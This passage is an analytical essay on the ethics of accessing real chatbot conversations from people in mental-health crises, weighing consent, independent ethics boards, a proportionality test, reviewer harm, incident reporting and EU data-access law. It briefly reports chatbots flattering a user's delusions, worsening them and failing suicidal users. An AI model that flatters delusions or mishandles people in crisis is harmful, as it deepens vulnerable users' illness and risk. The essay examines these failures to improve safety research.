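There is little direct evidence on whether research access would stop people from confiding in a chatbot. In *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 768 college students to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot for questions about stress and seeking help. Each description of the chatbot included a promise to collect little personal information and protect what students disclosed, a warning that the chatbot could not replace professional care, both, or neither.

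On a five-point scale, the privacy promise alone raised students' average intention to use the chatbot in appropriate situations from 3.28 to 3.66. It hardly changed their intention to seek professional help (3.34 to 3.39). The warning about professional care raised that intention to 3.77. This suggests that privacy affects whether people use a chatbot more than whether they seek professional help.

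The students were only imagining a chatbot, and nobody told them that a psychologist might read their messages. Learning about a human reader could also put people off much more than not being given a reassurance. Other research shows that people change what they do when they think someone is watching. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that visits to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance.

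The harm from deterring people depends on where they go instead. A man who stops writing to a chatbot that flatters his delusions may be better off, but someone like Sophie Rottenberg, who NPR reports had told nobody else, might tell no one at all. Before expanding access, companies could test for deterrence by showing some users a plain notice that people may read their conversations and asking, with their consent, whether it changed what they were willing to write.

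Keeping access secret would avoid deterring users only until someone found out. People who learn about data sharing from a news report, as happened with Crisis Text Line, have reason to doubt the organisation's other promises.

Reading these conversations can also harm the people who review them. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US content moderators who said the work had harmed their mental health. Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing text for OpenAI, including descriptions of suicide and self-harm, told *Time* in 2023 that it had left them traumatised. Psychologists have more training, but they may find it particularly hard to read a user's suicide plan weeks after it was written and never learn whether the user is alive.

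Written tests that replace real logs can still distress the people who work on them. Rein and colleagues let DistressBench's contributors decline or return tasks without penalty and offered them support, but their paper does not report how the contributors coped. They considered the long sessions in which people tried to provoke harmful replies the most intensive. Because harm to readers counts against a study even if no user is harmed, research teams should limit how much each person reads, let people stop without losing pay, and record how they are doing.

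### Three views of what companies owe

Some people think companies have a duty to examine users' conversations for safety problems. A company whose product talks with more than a million suicidal people a week, and which records the product's replies, can hardly say it had no way of knowing about dangerous ones. Its responsibility is greater if the chatbot made a delusion worse. On this view, leaving conversations unread protects the company at least as much as it protects users, because the next suicidal person receives the same bad reply. Former Crisis Text Line board member danah boyd similarly argued that it would be unethical not to learn from past conversations. Stamatis and colleagues also want companies to check real conversations continuously instead of relying on a one-time test.

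Others think it is wrong to use people in crisis for research without their real consent. The man wrote because he needed help, and a stranger has no right to read what amounts to his diary, however important the study. If companies can skip consent whenever the benefit is large enough, the people with the most painful stories will lose their privacy first, because their conversations are the most useful. Tim Reierson's criticism of Crisis Text Line rests partly on this view, and the privacy group EPIC is similarly strict about commercial research.

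A third group would allow access only under independent control. Eysenbach, the journal editor who oversaw the Crisis Text Line exchange, wants ethics boards of academics with no stake in the organisation's success. The group argues that companies have a duty to find failures but also an interest in hiding them, and that users cannot judge each study for themselves. It therefore wants someone outside the company to decide what the company may read.

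Companies that want to use conversations without consent should first show that donated logs, consenting users and simulations could not answer their research question. People who believe companies have a duty to examine conversations would answer calls for consent by pointing to the people who get hurt later. However, a duty to repair a product does not include a right to every possible source of information. A carmaker has to investigate crashes, but it may not record what people say in every car to prevent the next one.

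Defenders of consent also have a good objection to ethics boards, which can decide that a study is reasonable but cannot agree on the man's behalf to share his story. Boards also have no effect on decisions that nobody brings to them. Eysenbach notes that the ethics committee members who wrote the Crisis Text Line paper were apparently not consulted about sharing data with Loris.ai.

That failure supports giving a board more authority. It does not show that consent would have worked better, since the texters had supposedly accepted terms that covered research. A board with enough authority could have rejected the commercial use even if every texter had clicked "agree". It could also catch weaknesses that an individual user would never see, such as a sample too small to find anything.

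The most serious difficulty with independent control is that it can be slow. A company that discovers a dangerous reply should not have to wait for the board before correcting it. The board can approve standard procedures in advance, allow urgent repairs, and review afterwards who read which conversations. The company can then act on its duty, users keep the right to refuse wherever asking them is feasible, and someone without a stake in the product decides the difficult cases.

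### A proportionality test

European courts often use a proportionality test to decide whether an interference with a right is justified. They consider whether the aim is legitimate, whether the measure helps achieve it, whether a less intrusive measure would work as well, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm. Companies use crisis conversations in such different ways that a single answer for every use would be misleading.

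Automated counting is the easiest kind of access to justify. A company has a legitimate reason to know how often its chatbot fails suicidal users and whether an update has made things worse. OpenAI's results show that live counts can detect changes that constructed tests miss, and simulations cannot measure how common a failure is among real users. Nobody has to read the conversations, although the software may attach a label such as "suicidal" to an account. The company should delete these labels after counting them, unless it needs them to help the user. With that safeguard and a clear notice, counting without individual consent is reasonable.

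Clinicians who read samples have an equally good aim, and the Ash study shows that they can find things nobody expected. It is harder to show that they need to read the conversations. The company should begin with conversations from people who have agreed, and use others only if it can explain what the first group is likely to miss. It should also state how many conversations it needs. If 300 crisis conversations would answer the question, reading flagged conversations indefinitely is unnecessary. Even a justified sample needs good de-identification and a plan for people still in danger, because the harm to one user could be severe. These conditions support permission for particular studies and count against routine access.

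Academics could use the same conversations to check what a company says about itself. They might find failures that its staff overlooked, and they are freer than staff to publish what they find. But for many questions, donated logs would serve them nearly as well, as would writing a test for the company to run on its own server. When they need transcripts, reading them in a secure environment is less intrusive than taking copies. Sharing is justified when the research needs transcripts and academics read them in such an environment, provided that the company cannot veto the results.

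Training on real conversations is harder to justify because it is hard to undo. The case is strongest for classifiers that detect crises, because a classifier trained only on data from people who consent may miss people unlike them. Slingshot trained Ash's safety classifier on real usage instead of invented examples, yet it missed at least 80 conversations with signs of risk. The need for real conversations is much weaker when teaching a chatbot what to say. Clinicians can write good replies, as they did for OpenAI, and a company can ask users for permission to use any real conversations it still needs. General training should therefore require a separate opt-in, while an independent board could approve an exception for crisis detection.

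Commercial reuse is not justified unless the user has clearly chosen it. Building a customer service tool or a more engaging companion can be a legitimate business aim, but it doesn't help people in crisis in a way that could justify reading their messages, and other data would usually be enough. The loss of trust would also hurt safety research, because a user who sees one conversation reused for profit has little reason to donate another.

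### Who benefits and who controls the findings

This research burdens people who are suicidal or psychotic now, while most of its benefits go to later users and the company. The company's interests can also conflict with those of its users. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* cites a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 that described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. A log that shows when a lonely person feels understood could help a company direct that person towards friends or build a product that replaces them. Limits on how these logs are used therefore have to cover product teams as well as outside buyers.

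Companies also control much of what the public learns. OpenAI defined what counted as a good reply, measured its own progress and chose to publish relative improvements. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) announced an open test that the company developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. An open test is more useful than a private one because others can examine it, though OpenAI still helped define a good answer. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* blames the companies' "intentional opacity" for much of the gap in knowledge.

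Outside tests can also have conflicts of interest. Scale AI, the data company behind DistressBench, tested models made by Meta, its part-owner. Transluce relied on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for special access, but it published a template of the agreements it had signed and detailed the conditions. Readers can use these to judge how much the companies could influence the work.

Herington, Li and Pisani (2024), in *Expanding the Role of Justice in Secondary Research Using Digital Psychological Data*, argue that removing identifying details does not make such research ethical. Pisani had also led the Crisis Text Line paper. A study can harm people without identifying them, for example by leading employers to associate a minority group with suicide. Eysenbach lists the six conditions that Herington, Li and Pisani recommend.

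| Condition | What it could require for crisis conversations |
|---|---|
| Create socially valuable knowledge | Ask a question whose answer could change how chatbots respond |
| Share benefits and burdens fairly | Make safety findings and tests available to other developers |
| Be transparent about how data is used | Tell all users who may read their conversations and why |
| Let people withdraw their data | Offer a simple way out before analysis and explain when it becomes too late |
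| Give stakeholders a say | Involve people who have been through a crisis in designing the study |
| Report results responsibly | Publish failure rates without recognisable stories or claims that stigmatise a group |

OpenAI's 2025 work did well on the first condition and involved many clinicians. Its published account does not describe a way for users to withdraw from the study or a role for people who had been suicidal. The work would have been easier to judge if the account had included actual failure rates alongside the percentage reductions.

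Fairness can be a reason both to exclude minority groups' conversations and to include them. *Ethical Imperatives for Working With Diverse Populations in Digital Research* points out that people from minority groups may be easier to re-identify in reused data, but that leaving them out makes research less representative. A company that drops every conversation in a rare language protects those speakers' privacy but misses the chatbot's mistakes in that language. It would do better to recruit some of those speakers openly and pay for extra protection.

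If companies shared anonymised harm reports, as the Stanford-led team wants, researchers could answer some questions using far fewer conversations. Drug companies in the United States already have to tell the Food and Drug Administration about serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days of learning about them. An equivalent report about a chatbot could give the model version, the kind of harm, the chatbot's behaviour and whether any safeguard had worked, without including the transcript. Investigators could then request the transcript in the few cases where they needed it.

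These reports could show that the same failure had occurred at several companies. They would not prove that a chatbot had caused a death, and a company that looked harder for harm would have more to report. The EU's AI Act already requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths, to regulators. Independent researchers would benefit more if regulators published enough detail to compare the cases.

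The EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal route to company data that does not depend on the company's goodwill. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks including serious harm to mental well-being. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The regulator decides whether the request is justified and can require researchers to work in a secure environment.

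The act applies to chatbots only as far as they fit its categories, and these access rules cover a service only after the Commission designates it. A service becomes eligible once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU. In autumn 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature, and the Commission began examining whether to designate it. A designation limited to search would not clearly cover a conversation like the man's, in which he looked nothing up. Even under a broader designation, researchers would need a lawful basis under the GDPR to read about his health. They could first ask for failure rates and descriptions of the company's tests, which would let them check its safety claims without reading anyone's messages.
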